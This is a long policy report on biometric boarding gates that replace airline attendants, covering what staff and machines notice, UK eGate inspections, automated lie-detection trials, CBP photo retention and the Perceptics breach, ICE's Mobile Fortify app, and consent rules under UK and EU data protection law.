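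A small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country, which GAO summarises, suggests that profiling can also make behaviour detection look more effective than it is. Passengers whom officers chose by behaviour were more likely than random passengers to face further questioning, but no more likely than people with similar physical attributes. Ormerod and Dando's slides describe a case they observed in airport security in 2008, in which an agent stopped a student as part of efforts to prevent nuclear proliferation because he thought the student might be Korean, when the student was Chinese and studying business.

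GAO could not measure how much profiling occurred under SPOT because the programme's database had no field for a passenger's race. An attendant's suspicion usually leaves even less of a record, and the passenger may be the only person who remembers an extra question, a long look at a passport or a request to step aside.

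## What is noticed when a machine does the checking

By the time a passenger gets a green light, the biometric gate has produced a photograph, a similarity score, a matched identity and a boarding time. The photograph may also show a bruise or a frightened expression, but the software does not search for such things, and nobody has to look at the image. The gate does not register what people say, how they walk, whether they smell of alcohol or how travelling companions treat each other.

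| Passenger | What an attendant might notice | What the gate registers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone using another person's passport | The face does not fit the photograph | A low score and a red light |
| Someone drunk | Slurred speech, a smell of alcohol, an unsteady walk | A normal match, unless they cannot face the camera |
| A trafficking victim and the trafficker | One person holds both passports and does all the talking | Two normal matches |
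| Someone ill | Confusion or shortness of breath | A normal match |
| An attacker using their own passport | Possibly nothing | A normal match |

A biometric gate flags only passengers travelling under someone else's identity. Mohamed Atta flew under his own name on 11 September 2001, so a face match would have let him through too.

Airlines and governments have suggested other ways to keep noticing suspicious behaviour. Staff who no longer check documents could watch people instead, an officer could come to the gate when a match fails, and software could judge passengers' behaviour.

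### Staff who are free to watch

The Home Office's *Response to the ICIBI's report on ePassport gates* (2022) argues that automation lets trained officers focus elsewhere. Nobody seems to have tested this at boarding gates. The best evidence comes from Britain's border eGates, which the government introduced at airports in 2008 and which officers supervise in three roles:

- A monitoring officer watches the gates on a screen, looking for faults, watchlist alerts and people who follow someone else through.
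- A roving officer watches the queue for children at risk, trafficking victims and anyone else who needs a closer look.
- A referrals officer sits at a desk and deals with the people the gates reject.

David Neal, then the UK's chief inspector of borders, examined how well this worked. The pandemic kept his inspectors from watching the gates in any detail for *An inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2022), so they relied on documents and interviews. They returned in May 2023 to watch officers at Heathrow's Terminal 4, Luton and Stansted for *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2024).

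In 2017 the Home Office raised the number of gates one officer could monitor from five to ten, and automated some of the decisions so that the officer did less at each gate. Its guidance recommends stints of no more than 30 minutes, and never more than an hour. Frontex, the EU's border agency, also recommends a limit of 30 minutes when passengers are arriving steadily. Experiments since the 1940s have found that people who watch a display for rare events start to miss more of them after about half an hour.

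Officers told the inspectors that they often monitored gates for much longer than the one-hour limit. One had done so for up to three hours, and another said it was hard to concentrate after two. A third thought three or four hours was fine. The Home Office agreed to enforce the limit and later marked the matter as closed because it had reissued the instructions. In 2023 inspectors still saw officers at Stansted monitoring for an hour and 45 minutes.

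Monitoring officers do notice some machine faults. One at Stansted saw that a gate's exit doors had stuck open, left the desk and stopped a passenger until a colleague confirmed that the system had cleared the last person through. When inspectors asked officers at Glasgow about their main duties, the officers mentioned faults, alerts and people following each other through, but not protecting vulnerable passengers.

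Roving officers provide a closer test of the claim that staff freed by the gates will watch people. In 2019 Home Office analysts compared two groups of these officers at Heathrow's Terminal 2. One was a dedicated team that had taken a three-day behaviour detection course and a further day of training. The other group was not a fixed team and had not received this training.

| Over three weeks | Trained team | Other officers |
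|---|---|---|
| Passengers approached, during sample hours | 258 | 82 |
| Longer conversations | 43 | 18 |
| Passengers held for further checks | 17 | 3 |

The analysts observed the trained team for more hours, so the first row exaggerates the difference. They did not test whether the difference was statistically significant or measure how many of the suspicions were correct. Since behaviour detection has such a weak record, stopping more people is not enough to show that the training worked, but it does suggest that officers watch more actively when watching is their main job.

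The guidance recommends at least two roving officers when more than ten gates are open, but inspectors saw only one at Stansted, where 30 gates were open. Managers there admitted that the gates sometimes ran without any roving officers. At Luton, roving officers opened queue barriers for airline crew and explained to passengers how the gates worked. One roving officer at Heathrow spoke to no passengers in 20 minutes. More than half of the roving officers inspectors saw at Heathrow and Luton were seasonal staff.

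The inspectors also saw officers do the job well. One noticed that a passport had pages missing and sent the passenger to a forgery specialist, although the passenger was entitled to use the gates. Another arranged for 35 schoolchildren to go through with their two teachers. In the second report, Neal recommended training officers in all three roles to recognise vulnerable people and suspicious behaviour, and the Home Office accepted the recommendation.

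### What changed when fewer travellers met an officer

In the spring of 2019 the government opened the gates to visitors from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Until then, most of these visitors had spoken to an officer. The Home Office compared the results with those of the previous year, and Neal's first report gives the figures.

Officers referred 48 percent fewer people from these seven countries to counter-terrorism police in 2019 than in 2018, while referrals overall fell by 5 percent. Refusals of entry also fell, most sharply in August, when officers turned away 1.1 in every 10,000 of these travellers, compared with 2.8 a year earlier. The Home Office said this might be because the travellers received less scrutiny. Security agencies had accepted in advance that the change would make it harder to detect previously unknown threats,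 and were content with it.

The fall in refusals does not show that dangerous people got in. One regional director said that most refusals of Americans had been subjective cases, so officers may have stopped turning away harmless visitors. The Home Office did not track crime among travellers from the seven countries. It pointed out that refusals of all nationalities rose by 6 percent in 2019, which could mean that officers were using the time they saved to question higher-risk travellers. That would be the best evidence for the government's argument, but refusals could have risen for many other reasons.

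At Glasgow, officers sometimes switch the gates off and speak to everyone on flights they consider high-risk, such as those from Bucharest. Between April 2018 and December 2020 they identified 137 EU or British nationals as potential victims of modern slavery, compared with 60 across all of Heathrow's terminals, which handle far more passengers. Glasgow's figure is higher partly because the airport receives many flights from eastern Europe and officers use intelligence to choose flights. Border Force does not record whether officers identified a potential victim at the gates or at a desk. But Glasgow's staff evidently thought they would notice more by talking to people than by supervising machines.

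The question has become more pressing as Britain prepares for gates that do not need a passport. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of refusals and cancellations of permission to enter the UK*, found that in 53 percent of refusals with a recorded reason, officers did not believe the person was a genuine visitor. Officers usually need to talk to someone to reach that conclusion. At the time of the inspection, the Home Office had not considered what would happen when officers question fewer people. It replied that it was now considering this but had not measured the effect because it was still designing the system.

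### How far this applies to boarding

An attendant at a boarding gate should find it easier to watch passengers than a monitoring officer. The attendant stands beside one or two lanes instead of watching ten on a screen, and boarding a single-aisle aircraft takes less time than the Frontex limit of 30 minutes. Replacing attendants also removes fewer chances to notice suspicious behaviour, because they do not normally question passengers about their plans.

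Border Force has a legal duty to protect children, must post a roving officer wherever there are more than five gates, and can detain people. Airlines have no equivalent role at the boarding gate, and their attendants cannot detain anyone. British Airways expects staff freed by biometric gates to help with complex enquiries, but helping passengers was one of the tasks that distracted roving officers from watching the queue.

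An operator may also remove staff rather than reassign them. In September 2020, Heathrow cut costs by withdrawing the hosts who directed passengers to the border eGates. Several passengers then took babies into the gates at Terminal 2, which the hosts would have prevented. Officers caught them each time, but Border Force shut the gates for two days until the airport put four or five employees back in the hall. Heathrow had unusually strong reasons to save money because the pandemic had left passenger numbers very low.

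Cabin crew also greet passengers at the aircraft door and may notice someone who is drunk or ill, though removing a passenger is more disruptive by then. The gate may be the first place where airline staff see passengers who check in on their phones and carry only hand luggage.

The British evidence suggests that attendants freed from checking will notice more only if the airline assigns someone to watch passengers and gives that person no other tasks. No airline seems to have announced that it does this.

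### What a failed match adds

At American gates, CBP's outbound officers get a mobile notification when TVS finds no match. With a manual check, an officer hears about a doubtful passenger only if the attendant decides to call one. The notification does not depend on the attendant's judgement or willingness to delay the queue.

According to the Department of Homeland Security, if the manual check shows that the passenger is not the document's rightful holder, the airline looks into the case further. In some circumstances CBP officers do too, by taking fingerprints or holding an interview. The department says that failed matches rarely lead to an additional inspection.

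The notification concerns identity, and most passengers who trigger one have done nothing wrong. The officer who responds is therefore checking a nearly random passenger as far as drunkenness or trafficking goes. The officer may still notice something, but the notification was not a sign of it.

Like attendants, officers can get used to false alarms. At Luton and Stansted, the border eGates rejected many EU citizens because the Home Office had not deleted records of their earlier unsuccessful applications to stay in Britain. Inspectors did not see any referrals officers use their face-matching equipment for detecting impostors, and Neal suggested this was because so many of the rejections had nothing to do with faces.

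Wrong photographs could cause the same problem. Guild and Barclay, in *About Face*, cite a Guardian report that flaws in the Home Office's immigration database had left 76,000 people with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status. They also describe a woman whose digital record showed her husband's face. A gate that relied on that record would reject her and might accept him as her.

An alert is also useful only if someone can respond in time. At Heathrow in 2023, inspectors watched a referrals officer deal with a watchlist alert without a radio or a desk telephone. A colleague used his own mobile phone to call the supervisor, who arrived eight minutes later and asked whether somebody had called. CBP's notification avoids the communication problem, but the officers may still have to travel a long way to the gate.

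### Checks before the passenger arrives

Some checks do not depend on anyone at the gate, so replacing attendants with cameras does not weaken them. In the United States, the TSA compares each passenger's name, date of birth and sex with government watchlists before the airline can issue a boarding pass. The UK can refuse an airline permission to carry certain people.

Advance checks and face matching also strengthen each other. A watchlist check fails if a listed person travels under another name, and face matching makes that harder. A passenger who is on no list and uses their own passport passes both checks.

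Britain now requires many visitors to get an electronic travel authorisation before they travel. According to Tuckett, the Home Office's analysis concluded that this would do little to detect known threats and could make it harder to identify unknown ones. Tuckett considers questioning by officers one of the few remaining ways to find risks that do not show up in advance data. His inspection concerned arrivals, but the same limitation applies at departure, because a list can only contain people the authorities already suspect.

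### Software that looks for lies

The best-known attempt to automate the judgement of behaviour is iBorderCtrl, which the European Union funded with €4.5 million. It ran from 2016 to 2019 and included tests in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Before setting off, travellers answered questions from an animated policeman through a webcam. Software analysed small movements of the face and head, and a guard at the border saw a score and decided what to do.

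*The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) reconstructs how the developers trained and tested the software. They recruited 32 people and assigned each one to tell the truth or to lie. The liars got a false identity and packed a suitcase containing an item such as soap powder to represent drugs. Everyone answered 13 questions. The developers divided the video into one-second segments and described each with 38 features, including blinks, reddening of the face and the person's gender. They then trained a neural network to label the segments as truthful or deceptive.

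When the developers tested the software on people who were not in the training data, it recognised 73.66 percent of the lies and 75.55 percent of the truths. These rates are much higher than the 47 and 61 percent that ordinary people achieve. But the 86,586 segments came from only 32 people, about 2,700 from each, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would perform on anyone else. None of the 32 was a real smuggler with something to lose. Twenty-two were men and 22 were white Europeans, although the system was meant for travellers from outside the EU.

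A reporter tried an automated lie detector at the border between Serbia and Hungary and answered every question honestly. According to The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019), the software judged four of her 16 answers false and gave her a score of 48 out of 100. A Hungarian policeman said the result called for further checks, but nobody carried them out. She saw her result only because she requested it under data protection law.

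She may not have been unlucky. If the software wrongly labels 24.45 percent of honest answers as lies, an honest traveller should expect about four false results in 16 questions. If the errors were independent, only about one honest traveller in 90 would get none. Errors probably cluster on particular people, though, so more honest travellers would get none and others would get many.

In *Borderline decisions?*, Minkin and Brandner (2024) separate two objections to software that detects lies from facial expressions, which critics often combine. One is that the theory behind it is unsound, because psychologists disagree about whether fleeting expressions reveal lies or only suppressed emotions. The other is that it is not accurate enough. Minkin and Brandner point out that the dispute over the theory might not matter if the software reliably told lies from truths, which makes accuracy the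 more important question.

They compare the software's accuracy with that of a group of trained parole officers, who were right 76.7 percent of the time. That comparison is weak, since professionals did no better than students in a much larger body of research. Their stronger point is that nobody has published the results of the tests in Hungary, Latvia and Greece, the only ones that involved real borders.

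AVATAR, an American kiosk that began as a University of Arizona prototype, works similarly. It interviews travellers through an animated agent and uses eye tracking, among other methods, to look for signs of deception. Its developers tested it on the southern US border and, in 2012, tried an early version with border guards from several EU countries. Its reported accuracy is 80 to 85 percent, but Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik wrote in 2019 that little was known about the outcomes of these tests. They said the same about a 2011 trial in which the UK Border Agency used facial and thermal imaging to look for stress and deception at an immigration desk.

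### The lawsuit over iBorderCtrl

Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued the EU agency that managed the research grant to obtain documents about the project. His *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research* calls the first round a partial success, because the agency had to release many documents in full or with redactions. The agency withheld others to protect the companies' commercial interests.

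Breyer appealed, arguing that the public interest should come first. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the refusal on 7 September 2023 (De Bandt, *Breyer Case*). ARTICLE 19's *EU: Court denies full transparency about emotion recognition* criticises the decision and notes that the lower court had given weight to the project's early stage. Companies can therefore keep parts of publicly funded research on lie detection secret at the stage when outside scientists could most easily influence it.

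The European Commission has played down the project's significance. In *Parliamentary question*, Johansson (2020) described it to members of the European Parliament as completed research in which deception detection was one of several components.

### What European law allows

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. The Act has banned this in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. An airport therefore may not use cameras to infer its attendants' emotions, but the ban does not cover passengers.

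Outside workplaces and schools, the Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk but legal. It treats lie detectors used by public authorities in migration and border control the same way, where other EU or national law permits them. Developers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, use suitable training data, test for accuracy and make human oversight possible, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

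A successor to iBorderCtrl could therefore be lawful in the EU, though its developers would struggle to meet the requirements with data from 32 people. The Act does not govern the boarding gates at Heathrow or Miami.

Video software that counts people in a queue or spots an abandoned bag does not infer emotions or intentions, so it falls outside these rules. It could alert an attendant when someone has collapsed or slipped through behind another passenger. Judging whether a passenger is frightened of a companion is much harder, and there seems to be no published evaluation from 2025 or 2026 of software that attempts it at a boarding gate.

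## What the gate records and where the images go

An attendant who compares a passenger with a passport photograph keeps no picture. The airline's system records when someone scanned the boarding pass, and the attendant has probably forgotten the face by the end of the shift. A biometric gate adds a photograph of the passenger, a template computed from it, and a record that the face matched at a particular gate and minute. Whoever holds these records can copy them, store them for decades and search them for reasons unrelated to the flight.

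### One photograph from Miami

Suppose a German tourist flies home from Miami to Munich. The gate camera sends her picture to TVS over an encrypted connection, and TVS sends back "match" or "no match". According to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the reply replaces her name with an identifier that combines a sequence number for that flight with her booking's record locator. The result is therefore the only new thing the airline learns about her. However, anyone with access to the booking system can use the locator to look her up, so the identifier is not anonymous.

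CBP keeps the photograph in its own cloud storage for up to 14 days to confirm identities, check the software's accuracy and audit the system. It also sends a copy to IDENT, DHS's central biometric database. The DHS inspector general's *Review of CBP's Major Cybersecurity Incident during a 2019 Biometric Pilot* (2020) said that IDENT covered more than 250 million people and that DHS shares it with the Departments of Justice and Defense.

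IDENT keeps certain records for up to 75 years, so if the tourist is 30, her picture could still be there when she is 105. DHS justifies the period by the need to hold the biometrics of "subjects of interest" in immigration and law enforcement, but CBP also sends IDENT photographs of ordinary holidaymakers.

CBP deletes a US citizen's photograph once it has confirmed her citizenship. The 12-hour limit for deletion exists mainly for network faults, when photographs wait in a queue until the connection returns.

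| What the system holds | How long, for a US citizen | How long, for a foreign national |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph on the airline's or airport's equipment | Until it reaches CBP | Until it reaches CBP |
| Photograph in CBP's cloud | Until CBP confirms citizenship, 12 hours at most | Up to 14 days |
| Copy of the photograph in IDENT | Normally none | Up to 75 years |
| Flight gallery in the matching service | Up to 12 hours after departure | Up to 12 hours after departure |

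Green card holders count as foreign nationals here, even after decades in the United States. Americans with a second nationality are treated the same way if they present the other country's passport, unless they can show proof of US citizenship. DHS also says it transfers photographs of citizens in Global Entry, its fast-track programme for returning travellers, to IDENT. It is unclear whether these include pictures from boarding gates.

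A commenter on the 2025 rule asked whether CBP could delete the biometric data and keep only the record that a person had left. DHS replied that it could not, because the law requires a system that compares the biometrics of people arriving and departing. That is a good reason to keep an arrival photograph until the visitor leaves, but a weaker one for keeping the departure photograph for decades after the comparison. The extra picture does make the next match easier, though, and could expose someone who returns under another name.

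Deleting a citizen's gate photograph removes only the newest picture. The government still has the passport photograph that TVS compared it with.

### What airlines and airports must delete

CBP forbids airlines, airports and their suppliers to keep the photographs for their own business purposes. They must delete each one as soon as they have sent it and must let CBP check that they do. An airline that wanted to recognise its customers in a lounge would have to photograph them separately.

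CBP began its airport pilots in 2017 and had processed 2.8 million travellers by April 2019. By May 2020 it had audited only one of its more than 20 airline partners and had no plan for auditing the rest, according to GAO's *Facial Recognition* (2020). GAO recommended that CBP make a plan, and CBP agreed.

CBP then carried out one assessment in the 2020 fiscal year, five in 2021 and four in 2022, and planned four more for 2023. GAO closed its recommendation as implemented. DHS gives a total of 14 as of January 2024, which suggests that CBP kept to its plan. It says none of the assessments found a partner keeping photographs in breach of the rules. The department still used that count when it published the rule in October 2025.

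This is reasonable evidence that gate equipment does not routinely store pictures of faces. The assessments include interviews with the partner's IT staff, security scans and attempts to break into the system, so they should find pictures left on a camera or server. They are less likely to find pictures copied to another company's network. Fourteen is also a small number for a programme that had reached 32 airports by July 2022.

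### The contractor that copied the images

Perceptics, a supplier on a CBP project, copied travellers' photographs at a land border in 2018 and 2019. CBP was testing whether cameras at the Anzalduas crossing in Texas could photograph people in moving cars well enough for TVS to match them. It hired Unisys to run the project, and Unisys hired Perceptics to supply the cameras.

DHS OIG found that on at least three occasions between August 2018 and January 2019, Perceptics staff with permission to maintain the equipment also copied images to an unencrypted hard drive through an open USB port. They took the drive to the company's office in Tennessee and loaded the images onto its server, apparently to improve the product. CBP had not authorised this and did not know about it.

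By 13 May 2019 a hacker had broken into Perceptics' network and demanded 20 bitcoin. The company did not pay, and the hacker published more than 9,000 files on the dark web, which people can reach only with special software. The network held about 184,000 face images, or about 100,000 without duplicates, and CBP found 19 of them among the published files. Perceptics had also kept 105,000 number plate images from earlier projects for longer than the one year allowed.

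The contract required anyone who discovered such an incident to report it within an hour. Perceptics told Unisys, but Unisys did not immediately tell CBP, which learned of the breach from a news article about a week later.

DHS OIG found that Perceptics had broken the department's rules and that CBP's own security was inadequate because CBP had left the port open and the images unencrypted. CBP accepted all three of the OIG's recommendations but disputed the criticism. Nextgov's *DHS watchdog weighs in on 2019 biometrics leak* (2020) quotes a senior CBP official blaming a subcontractor that disregarded its contract and "normal ethical business principles".

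The inspector general has the better argument. Perceptics staff had completed the required privacy training and signed the rules of behaviour, and CBP had produced 56 privacy documents for the wider programme. None of this prevented the copying. Disabling the USB ports would have made it much harder, and CBP did so afterwards.

Boarding gates should be less exposed to this kind of theft, because the Texas pilot stored pictures for later analysis, while gate equipment is supposed to delete them. After the breach, CBP inspected equipment at four airports and a test laboratory. It examined three of the five sites more rigorously and found no travellers' biometrics on the devices, but it identified potential weaknesses at the four airports. The gates still depend on outside suppliers, and the 2025 ransomware attack on Collins Aerospace showed that hackers can disrupt many airports by attacking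 one supplier.

### What passengers gain

A biometric gate can also protect privacy. An attendant who opens a passport sees the holder's nationality, date and place of birth, and perhaps visas that show where they have been. If the gate identifies passengers by face, they can keep their passports in their pockets, where gate staff can't read, photograph or mislay them. This benefit is hard to judge because misuse of passport details by gate staff would mostly go unnoticed. The airline has also already collected many of the same details for the passenger list.

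Limiting each gallery to one flight also protects privacy. The system at a Miami gate cannot recognise a passer-by who is not booked on that flight. A system that compared faces with those of every passenger in the airport would reveal much more about where people go. DHS says CBP uses only cameras installed for facial recognition, in plain view, and takes no pictures from closed-circuit television.

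Some commenters on the 2025 rule wanted CBP to use one-to-one matching, which they considered safer for privacy. With this method, the reference photograph can stay on the passport chip. Alternatively, a passenger's phone could hold the template and send it to the gate for one journey, after which the operator would delete it. Neither design needs a central database of faces that a thief could copy.

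CBP replied that one-to-one matching would be slow and expensive, and would affect privacy more because airlines would have to read passport chips and send the government more information. CBP's objection has some force, since an American gate can now work without reading the passport.

Matching passengers against a photo stored on their phone or passport chip would protect them less in the United States, because the American programme exists partly to give the government a lasting record that each foreign visitor has left. CBP could match a passenger against the passport chip and still send the new photograph to IDENT. Heathrow's domestic gates need the picture only to catch people who swap boarding passes, so the operator could delete it once the aircraft has left without weakening that check.

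### "Other lawful purposes"

Under the 2025 rule, the US government may photograph departing foreign nationals "to determine identity or for other lawful purposes". DHS's summary of the corresponding provision for arrivals lists more specific purposes: determining identity, admissibility and whether the person has kept to the terms of their immigration status. Elsewhere in the same document, DHS uses the broader phrase for both arrivals and departures.

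DHS says that departure photographs will help it determine who is leaving and whether they complied with their immigration status. Several commenters feared that CBP or other agencies would use the pictures for surveillance. CBP answered that "biometric entry-exit is not a surveillance program" and that it uses face matching only where an identity check already takes place. It added that staff can see only the IDENT records they need and that the database logs outside requests. Other federal agencies and foreign governments may use the photographs if DHS approves and the purpose fits its published notices.

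This defence concerns how CBP runs the programme today, but the phrase determines what the rule would allow in future. "Other lawful purposes" could cover almost anything that another law permits. In practice, the limits come from the published notices, which the department writes itself. *Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit brought by three citizens and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, points out that the Privacy Act requires an agency to give the public 30 days to comment before it puts a database to a new use. This lets the public see a change and comment on it, but not stop it.

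The department already uses travellers' photographs for some purposes beyond their journeys. The hundreds of thousands of pictures in NIST's 2021 boarding simulation came from real border crossings, and the notices allow CBP to use biometrics for testing new technology. Nobody asked the travellers, though probably few would object to a test that made the gates more accurate.

### Mobile Fortify

The most serious evidence of reuse concerns the matching service itself. Federal agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by photographing their faces. Its users include Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people inside the United States.

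The best evidence that the app uses TVS is a DHS privacy document dated February 2025, which the news site 404 Media obtained through a freedom of information request. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary, *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, an agent photographs a person and the app sends the picture to TVS. If TVS finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints and search for them in IDENT. Just Futures Law (2026), an immigrant rights group, says in a legal advisory that the app also appears to search photographs from the Trusted Traveler programmes, such as Global Entry, and the Automated Targeting System, CBP's database for assessing travellers.

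Mobile Fortify can hardly be searching the galleries that boarding gates use, because each covers one flight and disappears within hours. Just Futures Law says the app compares a face with hundreds of millions of records, and Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the government databases behind it contain more than 1.2 billion face images. The app therefore seems to use the airport matching service with a much larger collection of pictures.

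This collection probably includes photographs from boarding gates, though that has not been established. CBP sends foreign nationals' gate photographs to IDENT, which the app searches at least for fingerprints. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet* describes an Illinois lawsuit alleging that the app compares new images with both IDENT and TVS. A US citizen's gate photograph should be deleted within 12 hours, but the passport photograph remains, and EPIC alleges that agents can search passport photographs through the Automated Targeting System. Declining the camera at the gate would not prevent such a search.

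A larger collection also makes a match less trustworthy. A threshold of one false match in 1.4 million comparisons is strict enough for a flight of 420 passengers. At the same threshold, searching 200 million stored faces for someone who isn't among them would return about 140 wrong people. To wrongly match only one stranger in 3,333, as in NIST's boarding simulation, the software could make only about one false match in 670 billion comparisons.

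Software that adjusts its scores to the size of the gallery would reduce the problem. The department presumably sets a stricter threshold for the app, which means it misses more people. Either way, the accuracy figures for boarding gates do not apply to photographs taken in the street.

The government's privacy document presents the Mobile Fortify app as a way to identify people agents encounter, and their associates. Agents had already started using it when the October 2025 rule, which contains CBP's assurance about surveillance, came out. The assurance covers the entry-exit programme, and Mobile Fortify is a separate programme that uses the same service. CBP's statement can therefore be accurate and still mislead travellers about what the technology does.

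Critics object most to the lack of choice. EPIC (2025) led a coalition that urged ICE to stop using its Mobile Fortify app, pointing out that people cannot refuse a scan and that the government keeps the data for 15 years, even for US citizens. CADE Project's *Coalition warns DHS that ICE's Mobile Fortify facial recognition app poses serious* reports the coalition's claim that ICE can treat a match as settling a person's immigration status even when other evidence contradicts it. If the coalition is right, a passport might not be enough to correct a mistaken match in the street, whereas at a boarding gate a mistaken red light leads to a passport check.

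Several lawsuits challenge the app or related searches:

- Illinois and Chicago have sued the department over its use of the app. A complaint described in Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* alleges that agents have used it more than 100,000 times since about June 2025.
- A class action in Maine, which Biometric Update's *Class action challenges DHS use of facial recognition against protesters* describes, alleges that agents used face-recognition and number-plate tools on their phones to identify people observing immigration operations.
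- The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wants the government's records on how agents use the app, according to its page *Investigating ICE's Use of Mobile Fortify*.
- EPIC and the three citizens sued in California in July 2026. They allege that agents photographed or scanned people who were lawfully watching them, stored the information and retaliated, including by cancelling membership of Trusted Traveler programmes.

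The last case is relevant to airports because it concerns the records CBP keeps on travellers. EPIC says agents can upload a photograph to the Automated Targeting System and search the system by face, as they would by name. The system typically keeps records for 15 years. According to the complaint, in February 2025 the department withdrew a 2023 directive that had barred it from using face recognition to target people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. These are the plaintiffs' allegations, though some rest on the department's own published documents.

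TVS has also spread within the department. Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues* cites a count of more than 25 DHS uses of face capture and recognition, nearly half of them associated with TVS. Many of these are probably ordinary checks at borders and airports, so the count shows how widely the department relies on the service but doesn't measure how much of that use is surveillance.

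### Why a face is harder to replace than a boarding pass

An airline can cancel a stolen boarding pass and issue another, and the old one is useless once the flight has left. A government can cancel a stolen passport. But nobody can replace a passenger's face, and a photograph taken at 30 may still help to identify her at 50.

DHS says that nobody can turn a TVS template back into a picture and that a template works only with one developer's software. If so, CBP could make stolen templates useless by changing its software and computing new ones from the photographs. But Grother thinks it is possible to work back from a template towards the face, which casts doubt on the first claim. DHS was also defending its own system and cited no independent test, so it is safer to treat a template as sensitive. A stolen photograph is worse than a stolen template, because a thief can compute a new template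 from it with any software.

A thief could not easily use stolen face data to board an aircraft, because they would still have to fool the camera, and most people's faces are not secret anyway. The greater danger is that a leak could show where a person was and when.

Perceptics' images were not linked to names or other personal details, and CBP judged the risk to travellers low. That was fair given what the files contained, but leaving out names protects people less when their faces can be searched. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to government agencies, claims to hold more than 70 billion photographs, many of them from social media. Anyone with access to such a tool could identify some of the drivers and passengers at Anzalduas.

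A commenter on the 2025 rule asked what protection people would get after a breach. DHS replied that a response team would investigate and choose among possible remedies, but it did not name any. The department can warn people and delete its own copies of the images, but it cannot delete copies a thief has made. Travellers may also never find out that an agency has reused their photographs.

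## Consent, law and oversight

US rules let the government require a boarding photograph from foreign travellers but let citizens decline. British and EU rules generally require the airline or airport to ask for consent first, and EU regulators have stopped schemes even though every participant had agreed to join. India's scheme is voluntary, but it started before the country's data protection law took effect.

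### Britain: fingerprints, then a "yes" button

BAA, which then owned Heathrow, planned to take four fingerprints and a photograph from every domestic passenger at Terminal 5, and from international passengers changing to a domestic flight. It wanted to stop people swapping boarding passes in the shared departure lounge, and promised to delete the prints within 24 hours. The ICO warned that the plan might breach the Data Protection Act, and asked why BAA needed fingerprints when photographs would serve the same purpose. BAA shelved the fingerprinting on 26 March 2008, the day before the terminal opened, and used only photographs.

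The ICO objected on grounds of necessity, not consent. The 2009 amendment to the Immigration Act 1971, which followed, obliges Heathrow to run a biometric check in shared lounges, so the domestic gates do not depend on passengers' consent.

Heathrow planned to extend face matching to all passengers and hoped the same amendment would cover them. The ICO told the airport in November 2019 that it would not, because the plan went well beyond what the amendment requires. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that Britain kept after leaving the EU, Heathrow needed a lawful basis for using any personal data (Article 6) and a further justification for using biometric data that identifies people (Article 9). A new Act of Parliament could supply the lawful basis, but Heathrow and the airlines would still need the Article 9 justification. The ICO suggested consent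 for Article 6 and explicit consent for Article 9.

Heathrow had planned to show passengers a full statement and have them press "yes", but thought this would take too long. *ICO signals an extended runway for Heathrow's facial recognition plans*, a post on the law firm blog The Lens, describes the quicker method the airport proposed. Passengers would join a queue labelled for face matching and walk past signs explaining that scanning a boarding pass there counted as consent. The ICO found this "largely inadequate". Passengers have to scan a boarding pass to fly anyway, so the scan is little evidence that they accept a face scan.

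The ICO accepted the "yes" button. Under Heathrow's design, passengers would press it at the bag drop, so it would not necessarily have slowed boarding.

Heathrow had also planned to test its method on real passengers and ask them what they thought they had agreed to, but its work with the ICO ended in March 2020, before this test took place. The ICO's approval of the button is therefore a legal opinion about the form of consent, and is not based on evidence of how many people read the statement before pressing it.

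The ICO thought Heathrow and each airline would probably be joint controllers, meaning that they decide together why and how to use the data. The airline has the legal duty to check identities, but the airport would choose the technology and benefit from it. Under the GDPR, a passenger can exercise their rights against either joint controller, so neither can simply pass a complaint on to the other.

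The legal position was different for flights to the United States, for which Heathrow considered sending photographs to CBP's matching service. The airport would then probably be a processor, acting on the airline's instructions. The ICO thought explicit consent could justify the transfer if passengers had a real chance to opt out while still in Britain. It did not decide whether sending an ordinary photograph counts as using biometric data, since it is unclear when a picture becomes biometric.

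These requirements still largely apply in 2026. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", such as preventing crime, that organisations can rely on without weighing them against people's privacy. But the list only applies to Article 6, so a British airline that wants to use facial recognition to board international passengers still needs an Article 9 justification, and explicit consent remains the obvious one. British Airways' Malaga trial fits this model because passengers had to opt in.

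The ICO also recommended that airports and airlines write a code of conduct for biometric journeys, but no code seems to have followed. Its advice to Heathrow was voluntary on both sides. In February 2024, however, it used its powers to order Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scanning to record staff attendance, partly because staff had no clear alternative.

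### The EU: who holds the key

In the EU, a passenger's agreement is necessary but may not be enough. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, published Opinion 11/2024 in May 2024 at the request of the French regulator. The opinion covers face matching used to speed passengers through security, bag drop, lounges and boarding, but not border control. The Board compared four ways of storing an enrolled passenger's face template.

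| Where the template is | Who can unlock it | Type of matching | The Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the passenger's own device | The passenger | One-to-one | Can comply, with safeguards |
| In an airport database, encrypted with a key only the passenger has | The passenger | One-to-one | Can comply, with safeguards |
| In a database the airport controls | The airport | One-to-many | Does not comply |
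| In a cloud the airline or its supplier controls | The airline or supplier | One-to-many | Does not comply |

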